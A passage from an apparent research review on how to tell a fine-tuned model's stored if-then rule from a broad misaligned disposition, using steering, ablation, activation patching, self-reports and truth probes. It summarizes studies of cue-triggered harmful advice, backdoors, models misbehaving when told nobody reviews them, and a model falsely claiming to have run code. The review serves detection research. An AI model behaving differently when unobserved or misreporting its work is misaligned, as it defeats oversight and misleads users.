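| Active trait (Design B) | 0.25%, 0.09%, 1.8% | 50%, 27%, 88% |
| Part of the rule (Design D) | 0.09%, 0.09%, 0.09% | 50%, 0.09%, over 99.9% |
| Both | 0.25%, 0.09%, 1.8% | 50%, 0.09%, over 99.9% |
| By-product | 0.09%, 0.09%, 0.09% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Removing the trace makes the trait rarer in uncued answers if the trait is partly active, but not if the trace is only a stored rule. The effect on cued answers shows whether the rule depends on the trace. For example, the conditional behavior in Gemma 3 12B depended on a constant vector, since the vector was all the model had learned. A stored rule could also leave a by-product trace whose removal changes neither cued nor uncued answers.

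A fall in uncued trait answers does not quite prove a global disposition. If the supposedly uncued prompt weakly resembles the cue, removing the resulting shift will also lower the rate in Design A. The intervention therefore needs the same careful baselines as the measurement.

Sampling is also a poor way to see a fall from 0.25% to 0.09%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a more sensitive measure. For each test question q, he took one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, and computed how much more probable the model found the misaligned one:

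margin = average of [log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)]

This margin can change long before any sampled answer does. But the model did not generate these answers, so a change in the margin may not affect what it writes on its own. Reporting the two terms separately is also worthwhile, because in one set of Nadaf's experiments every fine-tune made the aligned answers more probable too.

### Features that follow a number

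An August 2026 case study found features that tracked a cue closely but had little effect on behavior. A single researcher fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on conversations whose system prompts scored the assistant on five personality traits. A tag such as N=0.90 meant the assistant should be highly neurotic. Nothing in the data explained the numbers, so the model had to learn their meaning from the answers.

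The researcher set the neuroticism score to ten different levels and looked for features that varied with it. Some correlated with the score at about 0.9 and seemed to control personality, but steering with them produced little or no reliable change in the answers.

The researcher then computed a direction from prompts that described anxious or calm behavior. Steering along this direction did change the personality of the answers, so the direction could serve as a standard for judging the features. The table compares how closely two groups of features align with it.

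| Features | Median rank by alignment | Number in the direction's top 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the number in the tag | 7,695 | 0 |
| Distinguish anxious from calm text | 70 | 11 |

At all four layers tested, the number-following features were about as aligned with the direction as expected by chance, while the trait-related features were five to seven times more aligned.

The researcher had read one group at the tag and the other in text that expressed the trait, and this alone might have explained why they differed. To check, the researcher generated 90 answers and measured both groups in those answers. The gap remained, and the groups still shared none of their top features.

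However, across the same 90 answers, the neuroticism level specified by the tag had a correlation of −0.015 with the neuroticism expressed, so the tag was not controlling this trait. Features that detect a cue are unlikely to drive a behavior that the cue does not produce. The study shows that a model can represent a cue accurately without acting on it, but it is weak evidence about models that reliably follow their cues.

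A replication with formality in Gemma 2 2B found the same gap in alignment, but steering had only a small effect and failed in one condition. For refusal, steering against the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, and steering along it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 90%. Unlike with formality, detecting the prompt and producing the behavior used many of the same features, since 13 of the features that detected harmful prompts were among the refusal direction's top 32.

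The researcher guesses that a model must interpret a number in several steps before the number can affect its behavior, whereas a harmful prompt leads to refusal more directly. If so, the developer's case is probably closer to refusal, because the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." describes the trait in words, and features that recognize such a prompt could easily lie along a trait direction. A trace of an arbitrary code word would be less likely to produce a shift like the developer's 0.6.

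### How much steering a model needs

In the six-model experiment, removing the misalignment direction at layer 24 cut the unprotected model's misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. Average coherence rose from 96.5 to 98.6, so the drop in misaligned answers did not come from the model losing its ability to answer.

This is good evidence that something along the direction drives misalignment in an openly misaligned model. It does not show which part matters, because more than half of the direction's length came with harmless medical training. It also does not show that the smaller shifts in the inoculated models affect their behavior. The neutral-prompt model would be a good test case, since it learned a clear link between its prompt and misaligned answers. If removing its uncued shift also stopped the prompt from eliciting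 those answers, the shift would be part of the learned rule.

The researcher had planned to test the inoculated models by adding the misalignment direction to each one, with no training prompt, and increasing the steering strength until half its answers were misaligned. In the toy model, the base model needs a strength of 7 to reach 50%. Design B already has a push of 1, so it needs only 6, while Designs A and D have no such push and also need 7. A model that needed less steering than the base model would therefore have been evidence of representational leakage.

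The test failed because the models' text became incoherent before the suppressed models came near 50% misalignment. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so there were no doses to compare. Stronger steering would not have helped. In experiments with Qwen3.5-27B, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the most misalignment at moderate strength. At higher strengths, the measured rate fell only because the text had degenerated.

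The test might have worked with a lower target rate. To reach 5%, the toy base model needs a dose of 4.1 and Design B needs 3.1, so the gap is still 1 while both doses are much smaller. The same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, can also be steered to high rates while staying coherent. Nadaf computed a set of directions by having the model read identical answers after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker, so the difference could not come from the content of the answers. Adding these directions at five increasing doses produced misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Nobody appears to have repeated this on an inoculated model.

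Nadaf used the dose to test whether an edit to a model's weights had removed misalignment or only suppressed it. The edit was meant to stop layers from writing along the reckless directions. If it had worked, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited model before its margin rose. Both models needed the same dose, 0.15. About 97% of the newly measured reckless directions also lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

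This version of the test would miss the leakage that matters to the developer. Nadaf measured each model's rise from its own starting margin, which cancels any constant shift. Design B and the base model both gain 1 for each unit of dose, so they would look the same. To detect Design B's higher starting margin, the test would have to compare the doses the two models need to reach the same fixed margin.

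### When the same direction has different effects

The effect of removing a direction can depend on when it is removed. When Nadaf removed the reckless directions throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When he removed the reckless directions after training, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention. A developer who removed a trace and saw no change could therefore conclude only that this trace did not drive the trait, not that the model had no active trait.

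The intervention during training was also far from selective, because it stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was trained on. It may therefore have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

In their July 2026 study of Qwen2.5 models, Drake and Eberstadt removed directions from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on harmful medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from the most responsive layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction, or one taken from a model trained on insecure code, had almost no effect. The code and medical directions had a similarity of only 0.18 to 0.30 after a correction for directions that all activations share, whereas directions from repeated code runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. A developer who borrows a trait direction from another dataset could easily remove the wrong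 direction and mistakenly conclude that the trace is harmless.

Transplanting a direction from one model into another that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but shared fine-tuning can't explain it.

Their most surprising result came from steering during training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misalignment direction. In the first run, this raised misalignment from 24.0% to 51.2%. Over three runs, the average rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Pushing along random directions instead gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

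Their explanation is that training compensates for the push. Suppose training has to raise the toy model's log-odds from −7 to 0 while a researcher subtracts 2. The weights must then add 9 instead of 7. If the researcher stops subtracting after training, the log-odds rise to 2 and the model shows the trait 88% of the time instead of 50%. Preventative steering pushes toward the trait during training, so the weights have less to learn.

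Removing the misalignment direction throughout training helped when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with low-rank adapters. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code but part of a more distributed solution for medical advice. However, their insecure-code and medical-advice experiments also differ in model size, training method and intervention. Nadaf's removal of the direction worked completely on harmful advice, which suggests that the intervention matters at least as much as the data. Removing a direction holds the activation at zero along it, whereas steering away makes it negative, which training can counteract.

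A failed attempt to bring out a trait by steering should also be interpreted cautiously. Drake and Eberstadt added the misalignment direction to a model that showed almost no broad misalignment after insecure-code training. The steered model still gave misaligned answers at most 0.25% of the time. This would have been evidence against a suppressed trait, but the positive control, a model they had expected to respond to the steering, did not respond either, so the result is weak evidence about the model under test. The choice of layer also matters, since *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports almost no effect from steering at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B.

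Steering with a feature can produce bad answers even if the model does not use that feature to produce its own. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified features that made models misaligned when added, then steered against them in models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. How strongly a feature induced misalignment did not predict how well suppressing it worked. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest inducers failed to restore good behavior across domains, probably because fine-tuning had produced the misalignment through a different mechanism. So even if the developer shows that amplifying the trace causes harmful advice, they would still have to remove the trace at its actual size to test whether the model relies on it.

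### A push toward a word or toward a concept

An intervention can also show what a trace represents. Several interventions in *A balloon effect*, by Kim and Choi (November 2026), are relevant to uncued traces. Based on them, the paper finds that models represent a prompted preference for an animal as a concept and a fine-tuned preference as a push toward the first token of the animal's name.

When asked to continue lists of three-digit numbers, models prompted to love large or fast animals tended to write larger numbers than models prompted to love small or slow ones. While the models wrote, Kim and Choi held the activations at neutral values along directions for size and speed, which reduced the spread between 28 animals from 2.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Holding two random directions at neutral values left the spread at 2.8, so the concepts of size and speed were affecting the numbers.

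They also found a small group of attention heads that passed the preference on to the answer. When they banned digits from the lists, the model told to love ravens wrote the animal's name in 9.2% of items. Replacing the outputs of 16 heads with those of a neutral model reduced this to 1.3%. For the chub, a fish, the same intervention reduced the rate from 21.4% to 1.4%.

Fine-tuning created something much closer to the constant push in Design B. It made the first token of the animal's name more probable in all 29 unfamiliar contexts that Kim and Choi tested. The token's log-probability rose by 9.0 when the text was about a feared animal, by 4.9 inside number lists, and by 2.7 after "The capital of France is", where the token became about 15 times more likely. Between 91% and 99% of the increase came from neuron activity that was the same at every position. Restoring the neurons' original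 output weights in the last six layers removed 39% to 71% of the increase, which confirms that those weights caused much of the push.

The push toward the animal's name persisted even though two-thirds of the training examples were the original model's own answers to unrelated requests. This fits the earlier argument that normal examples can leave a small uncued tendency in place, since even a fifteenfold increase has little effect when the token was extremely unlikely to begin with. But the tendency was not really a preference, because models trained to like, dislike or merely mention an animal promoted its name equally, whether the context was about liking or disliking.

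The same could happen with harmful advice. If fine-tuning made a few typical opening words more likely, removing the trace would make answers that begin with those words less likely but have little effect on equally harmful answers worded differently. The developer should therefore test several wordings of each harmful answer, including some unlike the training data. Kim and Choi studied a harmless trait in two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so we don't know how often fine-tuned misalignment takes this form.

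### Patching a trained if-then rule

The interventions above mostly target the trait. A direct test of a conditional policy changes what the model knows about the cue and keeps the rest of the input the same. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, using small transformers trained from scratch on invented profiles of people. The profiles were based on five rules, such as that anyone named Bob is a builder. Some early training examples broke the rules, but the final stage used only examples that followed them.

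The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "This person is named Bob and works as a" and tried two interventions:

1. They set the attention from the last token to the name to zero in one layer and rescaled the remaining attention to make up for it. The model then broke the rule more often, especially when they did this in early layers.
2. They changed the name to Alice, so that the rule no longer applied, and replaced one layer's attention output at the last token with the output from the Bob sentence. The model became more likely to complete the Alice sentence with "builder". Early layers again had the largest effect.

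Neither intervention made the completions less grammatical, so general damage to the model does not explain the results. The first intervention shows that the model cannot follow the rule without the link to the name, and the second shows that the information passing through this link is enough to produce the rule's answer.

As Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge, the second intervention does not isolate the condition. The copied output could carry the name Bob, a signal that the rule applies, or the word "builder". Copying it into a question about where Alice lives could help separate these possibilities. If "builder" became more likely even there, the output would already contain the answer. *Test, then Route* solved the same problem for rules in prompts by swapping the rule's answers.

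*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors by copying each attention head's average output on prompts with a real trigger into runs with a fake one. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, a small number of heads had strong effects. The fake trigger is a useful control because both sets of prompts contain an odd string. However, a head with a strong effect may carry information about either the trigger or the behavior that follows it.

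A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues shows why patching and ablation are both necessary. They trained small models to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on which of the two the preceding examples did. They then changed the examples to show the other task and measured how much of the original accuracy a patch restored:

recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

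For the models that had learned the two tasks one after the other, patching one part of the second attention layer raised accuracy on copying the first letter from 3.8% to 81.6%. Clean runs reached 99.6%, so the patch recovered 81% of the gap (77.8 / 95.8). For copying the last letter, patching a larger part of that layer recovered 100% of the gap, so the layer could do the task. It was not essential, though, because another part of the network could also do it. When the researchers ablated the whole layer, the models still copied the last letter correctly 99.1% of the time.

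By the same logic, a developer could elicit harmful advice by copying a cued activation into an uncued run and still not know whether the model normally relies on that activation. Removing it on cued inputs would help to show whether it does. Neither test addresses the 0.6, which is a difference between two models on the same uncued question. To test that difference, the developer would run the fine-tuned model and the matched model trained on correct advice on each uncued question and, at every token, replace only the fine-tuned model's component along the trait direction with the matched model's. Comparing the margin between harmful and harmless answers before and after the replacement would show whether the difference made the fine-tuned model favor harmful answers. Repeating the replacement with the cue present would show whether the learned rule depended on that component. No published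 study appears to have done this with an inoculated model.

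## What models report about their rules and what they treat as true

A developer can also ask the model what it learned. Suppose the medical model, with no system prompt, answers health questions harmlessly but, when asked about itself, writes that it gives dangerous advice if a prompt calls it malicious. If nothing in its training data described that rule, the description must come from what the model learned by following it. The description is honest and helpful, so the trait probably did not produce it. This answer would show that a stored conditional policy can affect an uncued answer while the trait stays inactive, as assumed in the rule-knowledge reading.

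A successful report would not fully explain the shift of 0.6, because a question about the model's rules may activate the rule, whereas the developer measured the shift on ordinary health questions. A failed report would be even weaker evidence, because a model can follow a rule it cannot describe.

### Asking about the rule without the cue

Betley, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) with a game called Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret codeword without revealing the goal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on dialogues that ended just before the assistant won, so the codeword never appeared in the data. In each dialogue, the user also mentioned a made-up "SEP region code". The assistant steered toward "bark" if the code began with 392 and toward "ring" if it began with 718.

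The researchers then asked the models, without giving a code, to choose between a statement that their behavior depended in an unusual way on a particular feature of the user's message and a statement that it did not. The comparison models had trained on the same kind of dialogues, but with codes unrelated to the codeword. The internal measurements in earlier sections lack this uncorrelated-cue comparison. The models with a real rule gave the first statement an average probability of 0.95, and the comparison models gave it 0.75, across 20 wordings of the question and both orders of the answers.

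The gap is real but not very useful for diagnosing a single model. Suppose an auditor puts the probability that a model has a rule at 50%, then samples one answer. If the model claims a dependence, that probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. If the model denies one, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. A denial is therefore more informative, but the models rarely gave one.

The models' knowledge also lacked detail. They had no meaningful success when Betley and colleagues asked questions such as which SEP code would make the model try to get the user to say "bark". Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B tends to fail at going from B to A. The cue only switched between two codewords, so the models had a hidden goal on every training input. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the medical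 model's harmless state when the cue is absent.

A second experiment comes closer to that state. Some of the dialogues began with a system prompt telling the model to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a meaningless name, and used a different codeword from the rest. The models could later describe Quanta-Lingua's codeword about as well as their own default one. In the published example, a model whose own codeword is "bark" answers as itself, with no system prompt, and describes Quanta-Lingua's codeword as a sound phones make. However, the question has to name Quanta-Lingua, which is most of the cue, so the model may have partly recognized the cue.

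### A replication that failed

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B models to take risks only after a cue. The models followed this rule almost perfectly but could not report it. They were less accurate than the original model on questions about whether they had such a rule.

An earlier round of the work had given an even stranger result. The original model and a copy trained with an uncorrelated cue both claimed a hidden dependence more often than the models that really had one. The group considered three explanations:

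- chance, since fine-tuning may push answers to such questions up or down more or less arbitrarily;
- size, since Gemma 3 12B may be too small to have whatever GPT-4o used;
- a bug that reversed the sign of the result.

They then trained models to behave normally without the cue, as in the experiment they were reproducing. The uncorrelated copy now claimed a dependence less often than the cue-trained models, as with GPT-4o, but the original model claimed one as often as the cue-trained models did. The group concluded from this that a bug was not responsible for the mismatch, but could not tell whether chance or model size was.

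The second attempt also shows a weakness in the uncorrelated-cue comparison. In Gemma, the cue-trained models were no more likely to claim a rule than before training, so the gap between them and the uncorrelated copy seems to exist because training made the copy less likely to claim one. A gap like the one in GPT-4o is better evidence of self-knowledge if the cue-trained models are also more likely to claim a rule than the original model.

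### Reports from 2026 models

Newer open models also rarely describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models about their trained behaviors, some of which depended on a cue. Models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all gave a correct description less than 10% of the time. Size made no difference in this range, which covers the size of Gemma 3 12B, but it may still matter for much larger models such as GPT-4o.

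To get better reports, Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on many models with known behaviors, so that adding it to a model made the model describe its own behavior. On models it had not been trained with, the adapter produced correct descriptions 37.7% of the time at the smallest size and 77.3% at the largest. They also applied the method to copies of a larger Llama model that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. The reports often mentioned the compliance but again left out the cue, in this case encryption, perhaps because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in user messages, which the models never learned to write.

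Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model to report its behavior. They tested this method on Qwen3-14B models with seven hidden behaviors, including one that answers in French after a rare token. To check that the adapter wasn't just repeating the training data, they applied the same recipe to five checkpoints of the French model. They measured how well each checkpoint had learned its rule by how much more French its answers were with the token than without it. At the two checkpoints where this difference was 0.26 or less, the model correctly reported its behavior on at most 8% of the questions about it. At the three where the difference was at least 0.70, it did so on more than half. All five adapters drew on the same data, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

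Even so, these reports can't show that the rule was accessible without the cue. The adapter's training pushes the model's activations toward their average on the model's own fine-tuning prompts, many of which contain the cue, so it may recreate part of the cued state. A report also counted as correct if it mentioned only the behavior, as in "I switch to writing my responses in French". A report that omits the condition isn't evidence of a conditional policy, because a model that answered everything in French could truthfully write the same sentence.

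Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters also produced false reports. Across all eight models, including one without a hidden behavior, 29% of the adapters' responses described a distinctive behavior that did not match the real one, compared with 59% for the shared adapter.

### Whether the reports are guesses

A model could describe its behavior fairly well just by knowing how AI models tend to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Their predictions of what capable AI agents in general would do had a higher correlation with their behavior, 0.28, and the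 average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave, with a bias toward flattering themselves.

These were ordinary models without trained cues. For cue-trained models, the uncorrelated-cue comparison is the best reply to the objection. Both groups of GPT-4o models had the same general knowledge of AI, had played the same game and had seen the same odd codes. A guess based on any of these would give both groups the same answer, so it can't explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.75. Such a guess can explain much of the 0.75, which came from models with no rule to report. The gap can also be unreliable, as the Gemma results showed, so the comparison needs several training runs. Betley and colleagues used ten for the region codes.

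The comparison does not rule out that the trained trait itself causes the self-report. GPT-4o models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risk-seeking, but they also tended to describe a user's friend Lucy that way. A general bias toward risk would produce both answers without any self-knowledge. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector can reproduce the full self-reporting effect, which fits this explanation.

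The content of an uncued report matters more to the developer than whether the model gives one. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), openly misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful, and the ratings move back after further training realigns them. So if the medical model called itself harmful without its prompt, that would be some evidence of leakage. If it called itself harmless except under a certain kind of prompt, and did so more often than an uncorrelated-cue model, that would be evidence of rule knowledge.

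### Training on a small part of the model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared asking a model with training it a little further. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, ignored obvious dangers in a user's plans. Each copy had a control that was trained on the same user requests but always behaved well.

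They first tried to get the models to reveal their patterns. Some prompts began the model's answer for it, with phrases like "Honestly, the real reason I skip the safety warning in those cases is". Others asked the model to continue a third-person account of an assistant's flaws. A judge model counted an answer as a leak if it did any of the following:

- acknowledged the pattern, in itself or in AI assistants generally;
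- described the pattern concretely enough for a reader to recognize it;
- offered a plausible cause for it.

With 100 answers per prompt, the cue-trained models and their controls leaked at indistinguishable rates. The prompts already describe the pattern, so any fluent continuation is likely to count as a leak, whether or not the model has a rule. The result therefore doesn't show that the cue-trained models lacked knowledge of their rules, but without the controls, invented confessions could have been mistaken for true ones.

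Next, the researchers fine-tuned both groups on 450 open examples of each bad behavior, without the low-oversight prompt, updating only a random fraction of the parameters. When they updated 5%, every cue-trained model showed its own bad behavior more than its control did. Updating too few parameters taught neither group the behaviors, and updating too many taught them fully to both.

To compare behaviors that differ in difficulty, Kane and colleagues divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the parameters:

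recovered share = score with a fraction p trained / score with everything trained

They used this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Ordinary test prompts did not elicit this behavior, although a large automated search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not elicited.

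The extra fine-tuning creates new behavior, since it teaches the cue-trained model to misbehave without the cue, and with enough parameters it teaches the controls to misbehave too. It also shows how little the cue-trained model had left to learn. Four of the five cue-trained models recovered nearly all of their own behavior at 5% but not the other four behaviors, so their earlier training had not just made them readier to misbehave in general. That result also helps address the concern that the cue-trained models had about twice as many training examples as their controls.

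However, fast learning doesn't distinguish rule knowledge from leakage. In the toy model, both designs should learn the trait faster than the base model, because a small change to Design A's gate could release its whole push toward the trait, and most of Design B's push is also held back until the cue appears. Only Design B would start with higher log-odds than the base model, and the developer would have to measure that directly before any extra training.

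### Role-play and the truth probe

A global disposition might also appear in what a model treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They rescaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then measured "lift", which is how far training moved the scores of certain false statements toward 1.

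Researchers trained some models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested them on claims people believed at the time, such as that light travels through an ether. Some of these models were trained with persona fine-tuning, which used 300 in-character answers. Others were trained with Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on in-character descriptions of itself. A third kind of model was trained on harmful medical advice and became broadly misaligned. For this model, the table shows the lift for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

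The researchers also put false claims in the model's own earlier answer and checked whether it defended them when told that many experts disagree. A separate test checked whether it relied on such claims in later reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Lift on false statements | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
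| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model gave its identity in character 98.4% of the time, but the probe's result hardly changed. Training on harmful advice changed both the probe's result and the model's answers, even though only 6% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. The amount of training does not explain the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a Llama model to play Ada Lovelace with as many examples as the medical model had, its lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model on the same test.

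The persona results also show that a model can represent what a role requires without treating it as true. A second probe was 95.2% accurate at separating false claims the persona would endorse from false claims it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A stored rule about harmful advice could similarly be clearly detectable without changing what the model treats as true.

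The behavioral tests are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain facts unrelated to harm, so part of the 56% may reflect a general tendency to defend claims. Within a category, the probe's score for a claim did not predict whether the misaligned model would use that claim in its reasoning.

### Beliefs as a criterion for a global disposition

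A change in what a model treats as true is an attractive criterion for a global disposition because a conditional policy doesn't require one. A model can give bad medical advice after a certain prompt without changing its view of twentieth-century history. If the probe rated denials of atrocities as more true on uncued inputs, a stored rule would be a poor explanation. The shift can also appear when bad answers are rare. A Qwen2.5 14B model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.3% of the time, but its lift on historical denial was 0.23. That is more than half the lift of 0.41 for a medical model that gave misaligned answers 12.6% of the time.

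These two models allow a rough estimate of what the probe could detect. If the base model's log-odds are −7, as in the toy model, the insecure-code model has a push of 2.7 and the medical model a push of 5.1, so the lift is about 0.08 per unit of push in both. If lift is proportional to push, Design B's push of 1 would produce a lift of about 0.08, though two models and an assumed base rate are weak evidence for proportionality. Plain factual statements moved by 0.08 to 0.11 in the medical model, so a lift of that size would be indistinguishable from changes unrelated to harm.

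A missing shift therefore can't rule out a weak global disposition. It can't rule out a strong one either, because a model may be disposed to give advice that it represents as false. A shift also may not reflect a change in belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In their misalignment data, the false statement in a pair is usually also the nastier one, so a shift in the probe's score might partly reflect a weaker reaction to nastiness. The compliance probes that ignored the written rule had a similar problem. A raised truth score on uncued inputs would be useful evidence of a global disposition, but it can't serve as the definition of one.

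The study does not apply the criterion to a misaligned model trained with a cue. Its medical models had no cue, and its persona models were trained with a system prompt that was also present in the main tests. In one supplementary analysis without the prompt, persona fine-tuning lowered the average truth score by 0.32 on the probe's original scale. The fine-tuning therefore had some effect on uncued inputs, but the average combines true and false statements of every kind, so it can't show whether the probe scored the persona's false beliefs as more true than before.

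A direct test would apply truth probes to an inoculated medical model without its prompt, and compare it with a model trained on correct advice and an unprotected one. The developer would then restore the prompt and repeat the measurement, using the base model under the same prompt for comparison. If lift appeared only with the prompt, the change in beliefs would itself be conditional. If lift appeared without the prompt and exceeded that of the correct-advice model, it would be hard to attribute to a stored rule about medical advice.
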